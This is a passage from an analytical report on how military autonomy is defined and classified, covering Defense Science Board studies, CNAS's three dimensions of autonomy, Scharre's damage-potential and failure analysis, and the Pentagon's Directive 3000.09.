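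The Board used the Predator's data to illustrate perspectives. The growing volume of data required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of what the aircraft collected reached soldiers on foot. The soldiers may not have missed much, since hours of video of an empty road are no use to them and the Board doesn't estimate how much of the other 95 per cent would have helped. The Board's forecast is more alarming, because it expected new wide-area sensors to raise the number of analysts needed for an orbit from 19 to as many as 2,000.

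Responsibility is the vaguest of the five. The Board wanted machines to take over tasks that distract people from the mission, and claimed that letting the Predator take off and land itself could reduce 30 per cent of its operating costs. This could mean either a 30 per cent saving or a smaller saving within that share of the costs. The warning signs are more concrete: friendly-fire casualties, system failures that investigators attribute to human error, and units that blame one another over a drone.

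These examples show that unmanned aircraft need many people, but they are weaker evidence about the side effects of autonomy. The Predator had little autonomy, and adding more would produce the saving on take-off and landing and perhaps some of the savings on analysts. The trade-offs are still a useful checklist because they help a designer ask who will do the extra work that a new function creates. They cannot yet be used for measurement, and the Board itself acknowledged that balancing the trade-off in fitness would require a formal measure of brittleness.

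### Unintended behaviour as a consequence and a vulnerability

The Defense Science Board reserved the word "autonomy" for capabilities that people delegate, so its framework does not count unintended behaviour as autonomy. A drone that drifts away after losing its link, for example, is not acting autonomously under either this framework or the ALFUS definition.

In the framework, unintended behaviour is a consequence of design choices. For example, the drone that films an empty road has an autonomous route function, and the useless film is a side effect of how its designers balanced efficiency against thoroughness. The Board also noted that more autonomous platforms had brought new ways to fail, and cited research on friendly-fire deaths, including work on the Patriot air-defence system. It reported that engineers had no tools to predict whether groups of robots coordinating by simple local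 rules would develop the desired behaviour, or what would happen if the surroundings changed radically.

The Board covered outside causes in a separate chapter, under "external vulnerabilities". Remotely operated vehicles were slow to change plans, and delays or breaks in communication made this worse. Cyber-attacks ranged from blocking a service to taking control of the vehicle, and commercial parts could bring in weaknesses from the supply chain. The Board mentioned the denial of satellite navigation only to say that everyone already knew about it. In its oddest case, an enemy could shut down American drones by outbidding the United States for commercial satellite capacity. A classification based on technical causes might miss this deliberate hostile act, because it would cut the link without jamming a signal or altering any software.

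The chapter's other list, "self-imposed vulnerabilities", covers problems of the Pentagon's own making: overly restrictive rules of engagement, a lack of senior supporters, software that is hard to update, and a pattern of cutting budgets for unmanned systems after each war. It does not include malfunctions, and software errors appear elsewhere, in a summary of internal limitations. Cyber threats are on both of the chapter's lists, as an enemy capability and as something the Pentagon had failed to prepare for. To classify a crash by its cause, a reader would have to assemble the categories from several chapters.

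The Board proposed handling a lost link by putting more autonomy on board, so that the vehicle could detect trouble, assess it and replan by itself. This is sensible, but the Board's own discussion of brittleness applies here too, because software that can replan after jamming can also misread its sensors and replan when there is no jamming.

Testers already had trouble telling these cases apart. American test ranges usually confined an unmanned system to a scripted path. If it deviated, staff often aborted the test, in many cases by triggering a termination system that damaged or destroyed the vehicle. A drone that intelligently detoured round a storm would look, from the ground, much like one with a fault. The Board wanted testers to judge whether the system achieved the mission within its limits, which requires knowing what behaviour its designers had permitted.

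### The claim that nothing is fully autonomous

The Defense Science Board wrote that no fully autonomous systems exist, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines". It argued that people supervise every system to some degree, and that a scale of levels ending in full autonomy encourages commanders to fear machines that act without limits.

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) repeats the claim and extends it to people, stating that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. In support, it cites a paper co-written by David Woods of Ohio State University. Woods had been a member of the 2012 task force, so the later study is not independent confirmation. The study adds its own argument that, because every military act must follow policy, no military behaviour is, in a sense, completely autonomous.

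If "fully autonomous" means free of any human purpose or limit, the claim is almost true by definition, because people build the machine and decide where to send it. But most people who worry about autonomous weapons use the term more narrowly, to mean a machine that can select and attack a target when no person can stop it. A landmine can detonate in those conditions, and a drone with suitable software could attack in them after a jammer has cut its link. The people who wrote the software set limits on the attack, but they aren't supervising it in any ordinary sense.

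The comparison with soldiers has the same weakness. A soldier who obeys orders and the law of war is not fully autonomous, but it still matters a great deal whether an officer must approve each shot or has given the soldier permission to fire at will. The Board was right that commanders should stop thinking of computers as having unlimited freedom, but that doesn't settle how much freedom to give them over a particular attack.

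Both reports still use the language of levels. The 2012 report describes degrees of autonomy in satellites "ranging from limited to full autonomy", and its chapter on testing uses the phrase "As the level of autonomy increases". The 2016 study describes an Amazon packing line as fully autonomous. These are probably slips or shorthand, but they suggest that writers need some way to say that one machine does more by itself than another, and that the Board objected mainly to levels as a basis for design.

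### How the Pentagon received the advice

Jon Bornstein, who led the group that coordinated the Pentagon's autonomy research across the services, gave a defence industry conference an overview of that work in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015). The Pentagon had budgeted $149 million for the research that year. An early slide on the Board's 2012 report lists the framework's three views and adds that neither warfighter nor machine is truly autonomous, but it leaves out the recommendation to abandon levels.

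The plan itself partly follows the Board. Bornstein divides research into four areas: machine perception and reasoning, cooperation between humans and machines, teams of machines, and testing. He sets near-term and far-term goals for each, and none of the areas is a level of autonomy. He also wants people and machines to be able to adjust the level of authority during a mission, and this use of "level" answers the Board's objection about change. Yet the goal of one project is "greater levels of autonomous behavior", and a far-term goal for testers is to assemble the evidence for "a fully autonomous system".

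By 2016 the Defense Science Board had changed its definition of autonomy. It now said that autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an entity with authority to act within set boundaries. It classed systems that follow rigid rules as automated rather than autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to develop different courses of action and choose between them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

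The change in definition affects how lost-link behaviour is classified. In 2012 the Board listed automatic return to base among proven autonomous capabilities. Under the 2016 definition, a patrol drone that always flies the same stored route home is automated, not autonomous. It would count as autonomous if it weighed its fuel, the weather and enemy positions and then chose where to land. Both responses are planned, but a count of autonomous functions that included the fixed-route return in 2012 would have to leave it out in 2016.

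The 2016 study also sorts technology by function, into sense, think/decide, act and team, and estimates when each capability will be available. These categories resemble the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had used. In one of the study's diagrams, a human "on the loop" can permit a machine to act outside its designed constraints to take advantage of an opportunity. On this view, an action that the designers did not plan is not necessarily unwanted, because a supervisor may authorise it on the spot.

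### The return of levels in 2022

Penney and colleagues reintroduced levels for unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters and bombers. They complained that the Pentagon's existing five groups of unmanned aircraft were based mainly on weight, and partly on altitude and speed, but did not account for autonomy. They also wrote that the Air Force had no commonly understood framework to guide its work on autonomy. One of them, Christopher Olsen, was an Air Force officer who had worked in the autonomy division of the service's research laboratory. If they were right, the Air Force had still not adopted a common framework by 2022, although the Board had hoped every programme would.

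Their proposal, partly inspired by the car industry, has a "Warfighter View" and an "Engineer View". The Warfighter View divides an aircraft's work into core functions (controlling the aircraft and navigating), mission functions (such as running sensors and releasing weapons) and teaming functions (working with other aircraft). Each category has five ascending levels of autonomy. The Engineer View then sets out what a function must accomplish, what hardware and software it needs, and what data will train and feed it.

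Giving each category its own level partly answers the Board's best argument. A drone could have a high level for flying and a low one for its mission, with no need to average them. The levels also take account of people. Penney and colleagues say that a low level places a heavier burden on the human flight leader, who has to control the drone or choose its actions. At a high level, the leader states the intended outcome, then monitors and consents.

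The mission category could still bring back the old problem on a smaller scale, because it includes both running sensors and releasing weapons. Penney and colleagues want humans to consent to any use of weapons. If the patrol drone points its own camera but may not fire without approval, a single mission level would either overstate its freedom to fire or understate its control of the camera. Their diagram refers to the level of an "autonomy feature", which suggests a separate rating for each function. That would avoid the problem. However, a level assigned during design would still not show what happens when the link drops, unless users also assigned a level for that part of the mission.

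Penney and colleagues also distinguish automation from autonomy, but differently from the Board's 2016 study. They define automation as following programmed rules, and say autonomy depends on machine learning, in which software improves by training on data. A route planner that compares thousands of paths by hand-written rules would be autonomous by the Board's test, because it composes and selects courses of action, but only automated by Penney and colleagues' test. Elsewhere they define autonomy as the ability to direct oneself "in an adaptive manner", which might include the planner.

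The official vocabulary was still unsettled in 2026. The draft targeting doctrine distinguishes actions that humans initiate from those that AI initiates, which is closer to the Board's allocation of tasks than to a scale of autonomy levels. CSIS, however, was still using the phrase "fully autonomous".

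## CNAS's three dimensions and its measure of damage potential

Definitions of autonomy levels rarely match because people use the word "autonomy" for several different things. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz, both fellows at CNAS, separate three of them: the relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of task it performs. They took this passage from Scharre's article about Roombas and Terminators, so the two texts contain the same argument.

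The relationship between human and machine depends on whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. Complexity runs from "automatic" machines such as tripwires, which respond mechanically, to "automated" ones such as self-driving cars, which follow elaborate rules. Some people reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that learn, or that behave in ways nobody could predict by reading their code. Scharre and Horowitz concede that these grades have no clear boundaries. The type of task needs the most detail. Their list includes at least ten tasks for an attack alone, including finding, tracking and choosing a target, timing the shot, homing in and detonating.

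### A mine, a thermostat and a missile

A few household and military machines show that each dimension can change while the other two stay the same.

| Machine | Human role once it is running | Complexity | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Out of the loop | Simple switch | Blowing up whoever steps on it |
| Mechanical thermostat, nobody home | Out of the loop | Simple switch | Heating a house |
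| Learning thermostat, nobody home | Out of the loop | Learns from experience | Heating a house |
| Learning thermostat, owner watching by phone | On the loop | Learns from experience | Heating a house |
| Homing missile | In the loop for choosing the target, out of it for steering | Sensor and rules | Hitting the chosen target |

The landmine and the mechanical thermostat, like Scharre's mine and toaster, differ only in their task. A learning thermostat differs from the mechanical one only in complexity, and linking it to the owner's phone changes only the human's role.

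The missile is more complex than the mine, but a person chooses what the missile will hit, whereas nobody chooses who steps on the mine. Ranking the two weapons by the absence of humans therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by complexity. A single ranking would require deciding how much each dimension counts, and the attempt to add up the axes in ALFUS ran into the same difficulty.

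Scharre and Horowitz call all three dimensions spectrums, but the type of task isn't one, because tasks such as heating a house and blowing up a truck have no order until someone ranks them by a quality such as danger. The dimensions are also less independent in practice than in logic, since the task affects the other two. Driving through a city requires complex software, and shooting down a salvo of rockets leaves little time for a person to approve each shot. Still, the table has several exceptions to this pattern, which is enough to show that a single scale of autonomy can't replace the three dimensions.

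Some critics dispute the missile's entry because, they argue, a missile with its own seeker selects its own target. Scharre and Horowitz answer with the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it only at ships they had already found, because a torpedo sent to search for a ship would probably have been wasted. The torpedo therefore corrected the crew's aim at a target they had chosen. By this reasoning, the drones in Ukraine whose software takes over for the last 500 metres are also semi-autonomous weapons if the pilot has already picked the target.

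The answer works as long as the seeker has nothing else in view. If the crew fired a Wren into a convoy, it might home in on a ship they had not chosen. Scharre and Horowitz rely on tactics to prevent this, since a fighter pilot fires only when every aircraft the missile could detect is an intended target. That is reasonable, but it makes the classification depend on how people use the weapon as well as on its design. They also suggest the plainer terms "human-targeted" and "self-targeted", which would avoid much argument because they name the function in question.

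### How SIPRI used the three parts

Boulanin and Verbruggen adopted the three-part concept in 2017 and credited it to Scharre. They gave priority to the type of function and treated the other two dimensions as properties of each function. The operator's role and the sophistication of the software can therefore differ between a drone's navigation and its weapon. This is an improvement on giving the whole machine one rating for each dimension, which would hide those differences just as a single autonomy level does.

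They sorted the functions into five areas. For the patrol drone, following the road is mobility, picking out the truck is targeting, interpreting hours of video is intelligence, sharing the work with a second drone is interoperability, and checking its own battery is health management. Their 381 systems came from twelve countries, and they did not claim to have found every system, so the collection is better evidence of what kinds of autonomy exist than of how common each kind is. The only offensive weapons they knew of that could find and attack targets on their own were loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears.

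An official can use a map of functions to see what a machine does without a person, but not how much harm would result if the machine did it wrongly.

### Failure as a loss of control

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares the harm autonomous weapons could cause with that from similar weapons that keep a human in the loop. It leaves law and ethics aside. Scharre defines a failure as an autonomous system no longer behaving as its operator intended. He is most concerned with failures that lead to what US policy calls unintended engagements.

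Under Scharre's definition, as in the Pentagon's use of "failure", the cause doesn't matter, so a patrol drone that works as built but flags a civilian truck has failed. Failure also depends on what the operator intended, which can differ from what the designer intended. For example, a drone might lose its link and fly home on a stored program that its operator didn't know about. The designers planned that behaviour, but the drone has still failed if the operator wanted it to stay over the road. An armed force that adopted the definition would need to specify whose intention counts.

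Scharre gives several reasons why a complex system may surprise its users, including programming errors. Across the software industry, programmers make 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has sometimes reduced this to 0.1 to 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lower rate would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA got the errors in the space shuttle's software down to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers checked them.

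Parts that work separately can also fail in combination, and testers cannot try every combination of parts and operating conditions. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed how the software would behave there, even though the date line's location was well known. Scharre's source is a retired general's remark on CNN, so the details may be imprecise.

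Opacity, another item on the list, is a different sort of cause: it leads people to misunderstand a machine, which tends to turn a small fault into a large accident. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misread what it was doing, stalled it and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

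Besides hacking and spoofing, Scharre lists "behavioral hacking", in which the enemy exploits a machine's predictable behavior without tampering with its software. If the patrol drone always turned away from hostile radars, an enemy could keep it off a road by switching on a cheap transmitter.

Such tricks complicate Scharre's account of control. He argues that operators keep effective control by predicting how the system will behave, including when it will fail, and by correcting it when it goes wrong. Soldiers can't correct a mine, so their control over it depends entirely on prediction, which is possible because they know roughly where it lies and what sets it off. But if a weapon's own side can predict its behaviour, the enemy may be able to as well. Secrecy helps only until the enemy has watched the weapon long enough to learn how it behaves.

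Software that learns from examples is harder to predict. Scharre cites an experiment in which image software identified static and wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The software was usually as accurate as people, but no person would have made those mistakes, so no operator would have expected them. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he described how people trust a system to do more than they have seen it do. Drivers saw that a car could stay in its lane, assumed that it drove safely in general, and died when it hit a barrier or a parked fire truck. He expects systems to perform worse in war than in peacetime tests, because nobody knows beforehand what the enemy will do.

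### What determines damage potential

Scharre divides risk into the probability of a failure and its consequences. He calls the consequences damage potential, meaning the harm a failing system could do before a human can correct it.

Damage potential depends partly on what CNAS calls inherent hazard, which comes from the task and the place. A bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a self-driving car is more hazardous in a crowded street than on a test track. Damage potential also depends on how long a failure goes uncorrected, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs and a small drone with a pistol may both be fully autonomous, but few people would want the same approval rules for both.

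Each of the three dimensions affects risk differently. The type of task largely determines the hazard, and the human's role largely determines how long a failure takes to correct. Complexity mostly affects the probability of a failure, because a complex system handles more situations but is harder to predict. These links to risk give the scheme a practical use it lacked in 2015, when it was mainly a call for people to be more precise.

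Scharre illustrates the limits of supervision with a self-driving car in dense traffic at motorway speed. A steering wheel and a brake would give a passenger who isn't paying attention only "the illusion of control". At walking pace, an attentive passenger with the same brake could prevent a serious accident.

### Four weapons against a radar

Scharre tests the idea on two real and two imaginary weapons that attack enemy radars. He assumes they could all use the same seeker and software.

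| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Targets per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | About four and a half minutes | One |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | The weapon | Over two and a half hours | One |
| Semi-autonomous drone (imaginary) | The drone finds it and a person approves | Long enough to search a wide area | Several |
| Fully autonomous drone (imaginary) | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Several |

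Scharre and Horowitz calculated the two flight times from range and speed. The American HARM flies up to 90 kilometres at about 1,200 kilometres an hour, which takes four and a half minutes. The Israeli Harpy flies up to 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which takes 2.7 hours. The Harpy therefore has about 36 times as long to encounter a potential target.

Suppose a fault makes the seeker in each weapon identify friendly or civilian equipment as enemy radars. Each weapon can hit at most one wrong target, but the Harpy is more likely to find one because it can search a wide area for hours. The HARM can hit only what lies in its seeker's narrow view during a short flight.

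The difference grows when a unit fires several weapons. A unit might launch one every ten minutes and learn of the fault only when the first hits something. The first HARM comes down before the second takes off, so the unit can stop after one mistake. If the first Harpy searches for two and a half hours before striking, the unit will have launched 15 by then and may be unable to recall the other 14.

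The semi-autonomous drone sends a picture or other target data to its controller, who must approve each strike. If one missile goes astray, the controller can stop the rest. The fully autonomous drone could keep attacking the wrong targets, possibly over thousands of miles, until it ran out of missiles.

The comparison isolates the effect of human approval well, but it assumes that the controller will recognise the first mistake and stop. In war, the controller may not learn of the mistake for hours. The controller's information may also be too poor to reveal the error, in which case approval adds little.

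Scharre also points out that someone who fires a HARM can consider whether the target radar stands next to a school, while someone who launches a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable in general. Because a drone can return to base, commanders might send one on patrol before a war has begun. If a fully autonomous drone then attacked an enemy radar, it could start a war that nobody on its side intended, even though the radar was a legitimate target.

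### A calculation with invented numbers

Scharre gives no formula for damage potential, but a simple one shows how some of its parts interact. All the figures in it are invented.

wrong engagements per weapon = missiles carried, or missiles fired per hour × hours to correction, whichever is smaller

total wrong engagements = wrong engagements per weapon × number of identical weapons

Take 20 identical drones, each with six missiles. A fault makes each of them attack two wrong targets an hour until someone stops it.

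| Human role | Hours to correction | Firing rate × time | Wrong engagements per drone | All 20 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each shot | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Watches and can stop the drone | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 60 |
| Has no contact until the drone lands | 10 | 20 | 6 | 120 |

The person who approves each shot allows one mistaken shot, learns of the mistake half an hour later and approves no more. If nobody is in contact with the drone, only its ammunition limits the damage. Doubling the load to 12 missiles therefore raises the total in that case from 120 to 240 and leaves the other totals unchanged. Halving the flight to five hours changes none of the totals, because the drone would still have time to fire all six missiles. Only a flight of less than three hours would make a difference.

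A high rate of fire can cancel the benefit of human control. At one missile a minute, all the drones use up their missiles before the first correction, even those whose operators approve every shot. Approval limits the damage only if the operator waits to see what the first missile hit, and an operator under attack may not be able to wait.

The last step, multiplying by 20, is the most doubtful. It assumes that every drone meets the conditions that trigger the fault, and that no operator who spots the problem warns the others. Limited range could also reduce the damage, since a drone cannot attack six friendly radars if it can reach only two. The formula also counts shots rather than harm, and one missile fired at the wrong radar during a crisis may matter more than 60 fired in the middle of a war.

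### Whether identical machines fail together

Scharre considers the damage a whole fleet could do, because a flaw in one weapon's software is likely to exist in every copy. He argues that people are "idiosyncratic". One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one.

This claim is about how mistakes cluster, so it can hold even if machines make fewer of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. The chance of at least one mistake that day is about 18 per cent, and the chance of all 20 making one is almost zero. If 20 machines instead share a flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing each day, they make no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 20 attack the wrong target. The average is 0.2 mistakes a day in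 both cases, but an army can cope with 20 mistakes spread over several months much more easily than with 20 in one day.

The F-22s at the date line are a good example of machines failing together. Scharre also describes the Fukushima nuclear plant, where one tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators because they stood on the same low ground. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single event defeats several safeguards that seemed independent. Machines can therefore have a common weakness even if they don't run the same software.

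The claim about people is weaker. Soldiers get the same training, follow the same doctrine and look at the same screens. After the Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, Army investigators criticised its users as a community for trusting it too readily. If 20 operators all trust a program that labels a friendly radar as hostile, their approvals are not 20 independent checks. Differences between people protect an army best when those people have information that didn't come from the machine.

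Once engineers find a flaw in identical software, they can repair every weapon with one update, whereas retraining thousands of people takes much longer. Scharre doesn't weigh this advantage here. An army could also install different software in different batches of weapons, though it would then have to test each version.

Fleet size may matter more in future. Explaining why autonomy favours large forces, Scharre told 80,000 Hours that software costs almost nothing to copy once someone has written it, and that one person might launch a swarm of 100 drones. The same economics would also increase the number of systems that share a single flaw.

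### Normal accidents

Scharre argues that better testing can reduce such failures but never eliminate them. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can respond. In systems with both properties, small faults sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, so serious accidents are rare but "normal".

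The standard case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed and then stuck open, while its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, who faced some 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

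The plant had people on the loop the whole time, and they acted quickly, but they could not correct the fault because they didn't know what it was. When people supervise an unmanned system, the time to correction likewise includes the time they need to understand the problem, which may be much longer than the time they need to press a button.

Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable, but it gives no indication of how soon to expect one. Anything with a fixed chance of happening will happen eventually if people try it often enough. Scharre accepts that designers often cannot estimate the rate. The theory is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who promises perfect safety, but it is not enough to show that a particular weapon is too dangerous to use.

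Some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict safety programme. At the old rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only one, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE may not be the only reason for the drop. Scharre doubts that every armed force could meet such standards for every autonomous weapon. He is probably right, though an armed force could make a few weapons much safer without meeting them everywhere.

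A single Harpy is fairly simple, and its failure doesn't spread to anything else, so the theory fits it less well than it fits an air-defence network or two hostile swarms that react to each other. Scharre compares such systems to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. Regulators first blamed an automated sale that set off other trading programs. Other researchers dispute that account, and US prosecutors charged a trader with manipulating the market, but automated trading seems at least to have made the fall worse. Stock exchanges can now halt trading when prices drop too fast. Scharre repeated the comparison to 80,000 Hours, warning of a "flash war" that nobody has the power to halt.

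His remedy is to have a person approve each engagement, which stops one failure from leading to the next. Judging by the invented drones, this seems to work only at a pace the person can follow.

### Whether a person is a good fail-safe

Scharre acknowledges that automation may also prevent mistakes. Human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, while autopilots had made flying safer. He also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that robots could reduce civilian casualties. Scharre and Horowitz make a similar case for guided weapons, which let an air force hit one building instead of bombing a whole city.

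The best objection to judging weapons by damage potential alone is that a weapon that does more damage when it fails may also fail less often. In the invented calculation, a drone out of contact with its operator does six times as much damage when it fails as one that needs human approval for each shot. If it failed less than a sixth as often, it would do less damage on average. A failure rate that low is plausible, since machines don't get tired or frightened as people do.

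This is hard to prove. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were closer. Scharre adds that an official told that a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side may think it safe, but in a campaign with two million encounters between the weapon and friendly forces, that rate would produce 200 such attacks.

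His evidence that people catch errors consists mainly of stories. In 1999 the crew of an F-15E fired a remotely guided missile at a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened to show what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left the weapons officer steered the missile into a field. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, so he reported a malfunction. The system's satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

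In both stories, someone used knowledge that the machine lacked. The stories don't show how often this happens, because cases where an operator approved a mistake are less inspiring and so less likely to be retold. The margin was also narrow in Petrov's case, where a mistake could have led to nuclear war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov later put the odds at fifty-fifty.

In 2016 Scharre wrote that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that today's language models might reason as well as Petrov did, Scharre allowed that they might, but asked how reliably. Nobody has data on real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test such a system on. This objection is narrower and better than his 2016 one, because it would apply to any system, however clever, that nobody can test in realistic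 conditions.

Scharre recommends combining people and machines. He points to C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks the sky around them as off limits, and a person then confirms that each target is a rocket or mortar round. He also draws on "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team. But he concedes in a footnote that when players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected computers to go on improving until the human added nothing at any speed. If the same happened with targeting, the case for keeping a person in the loop would depend on moral responsibility and untested situations rather than on everyday accuracy.

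A human can also act as a fail-safe only while the communications link works. Scharre describes three rules for an armed drone that loses contact. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited lethal force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds on its own. The rule can affect the potential damage more than the human's normal role does. In the invented calculation, a fail-deadly drone whose operator approves every shot would do the damage of one wrong engagement while its link worked, and of six if an enemy jammed the link.

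## Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks: definitions by function

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, classifies a weapon by who selects and engages its targets, not by its level of autonomy. The Department of Defense defines selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement, which means attack. A drone's ability to fly, navigate and film without help doesn't change its category.

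The policy uses the word "levels" for human judgment, not machine autonomy. Designers must let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it uses force. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, objects that neither version of the policy explains what level is appropriate or who decides.

### The categories and their rules

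An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

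Semi-autonomous weapons can still be highly automated. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons falls between level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the system waits for the operator's approval, and level 6, where it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time.

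Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on its category and its intended use.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending staffed bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and firing only at objects | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, and firing only at objects | No |
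| Autonomous, using non-lethal, non-kinetic force such as jamming against objects | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

Exempt weapons still need ordinary approval, testing and a legal review. The directive leaves out mines altogether, although no operator chooses their victims.

A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for this purpose. This rule avoids the averaging problem in ALFUS, because a semi-autonomous mode can't offset an autonomous one. Scharre gives the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot as examples of systems with several modes. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

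The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. Scharre reads the 2012 rules as requiring an exempt supervised weapon to be in the same place as the people it defended, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The weapon can now be elsewhere on a network or aboard an unmanned ship. Scharre also notes that the exemption for defending unmanned vehicles isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. In terms of his work on damage potential, letting the weapon be elsewhere removes one way to correct a failure without a communications link.

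There is little public evidence of how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

### What counts as a failure

The glossary defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed". The word "perceived" covers cases where the machine is working but its operator believes it isn't. The phrase "intended or designed" partly resolves a problem with Scharre's definition, which depends on what the operator intended. The image software that flags a civilian truck works as designed but not as its users intended, which can count as a failure under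 the directive.

The Department of Defense lists twelve causes of failure without grouping them, and says the list is incomplete. They can be grouped as follows.

| Group | Causes named in the directive |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | Malfunctions; software coding errors |
| Human error | Human error; faulty interaction between human and machine |
| Interference | Degraded communications |
| Adversary attack | Cyber-attacks; infiltration of the supply chain; jamming; spoofing; decoys; other enemy countermeasures or actions |
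| None of these | Unanticipated situations on the battlefield |

Some of these placements are debatable. Degraded communications are an effect that either a broken radio or an enemy jammer could cause. Faulty interaction may be the designer's mistake if a confusing screen misleads a competent operator. A decoy is an attack, but every part of the weapon can work as built while the software classifies a wooden tank as a real one.

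The Pentagon doesn't expect to eliminate failures. The 2023 glossary defines minimising them as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It adds that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. The directive gives no number for what is acceptable and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

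### The dispute over unintended engagement

The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 version referred instead to force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target.

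Human Rights Watch argues that the new wording is narrower because the policy would still seek to avoid a weapon targeting a civilian, but not a weapon harming civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition to cover anything the weapon targeted by mistake.

Both sides are partly right. If a missile misses a military truck and destroys an empty barn, the 2012 wording seems to cover it, because force damaged something nobody meant to target. The 2023 wording covers it only if the loss counts as unacceptable collateral damage. If a drone fires at the wrong truck and the missile lands harmlessly in a field, only the 2023 wording applies, because the 2012 wording requires damage. Human Rights Watch's example of civilian infrastructure is weaker than it looks, because its quotation of the new definition leaves out the clause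 on collateral damage, under which serious damage to a power station could still qualify.

Not every failure leads to an unintended engagement. If the patrol drone loses its link and crashes in an empty field with its missile unfired, it has failed without using force against anyone. The directive's stated purpose is to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, so it is little help in classifying the crash itself.

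### Loss of communications

The 2012 directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. This corresponds to Scharre's "fail-safe" drone. The rule did not ban other designs outright, as they could still go to senior review.

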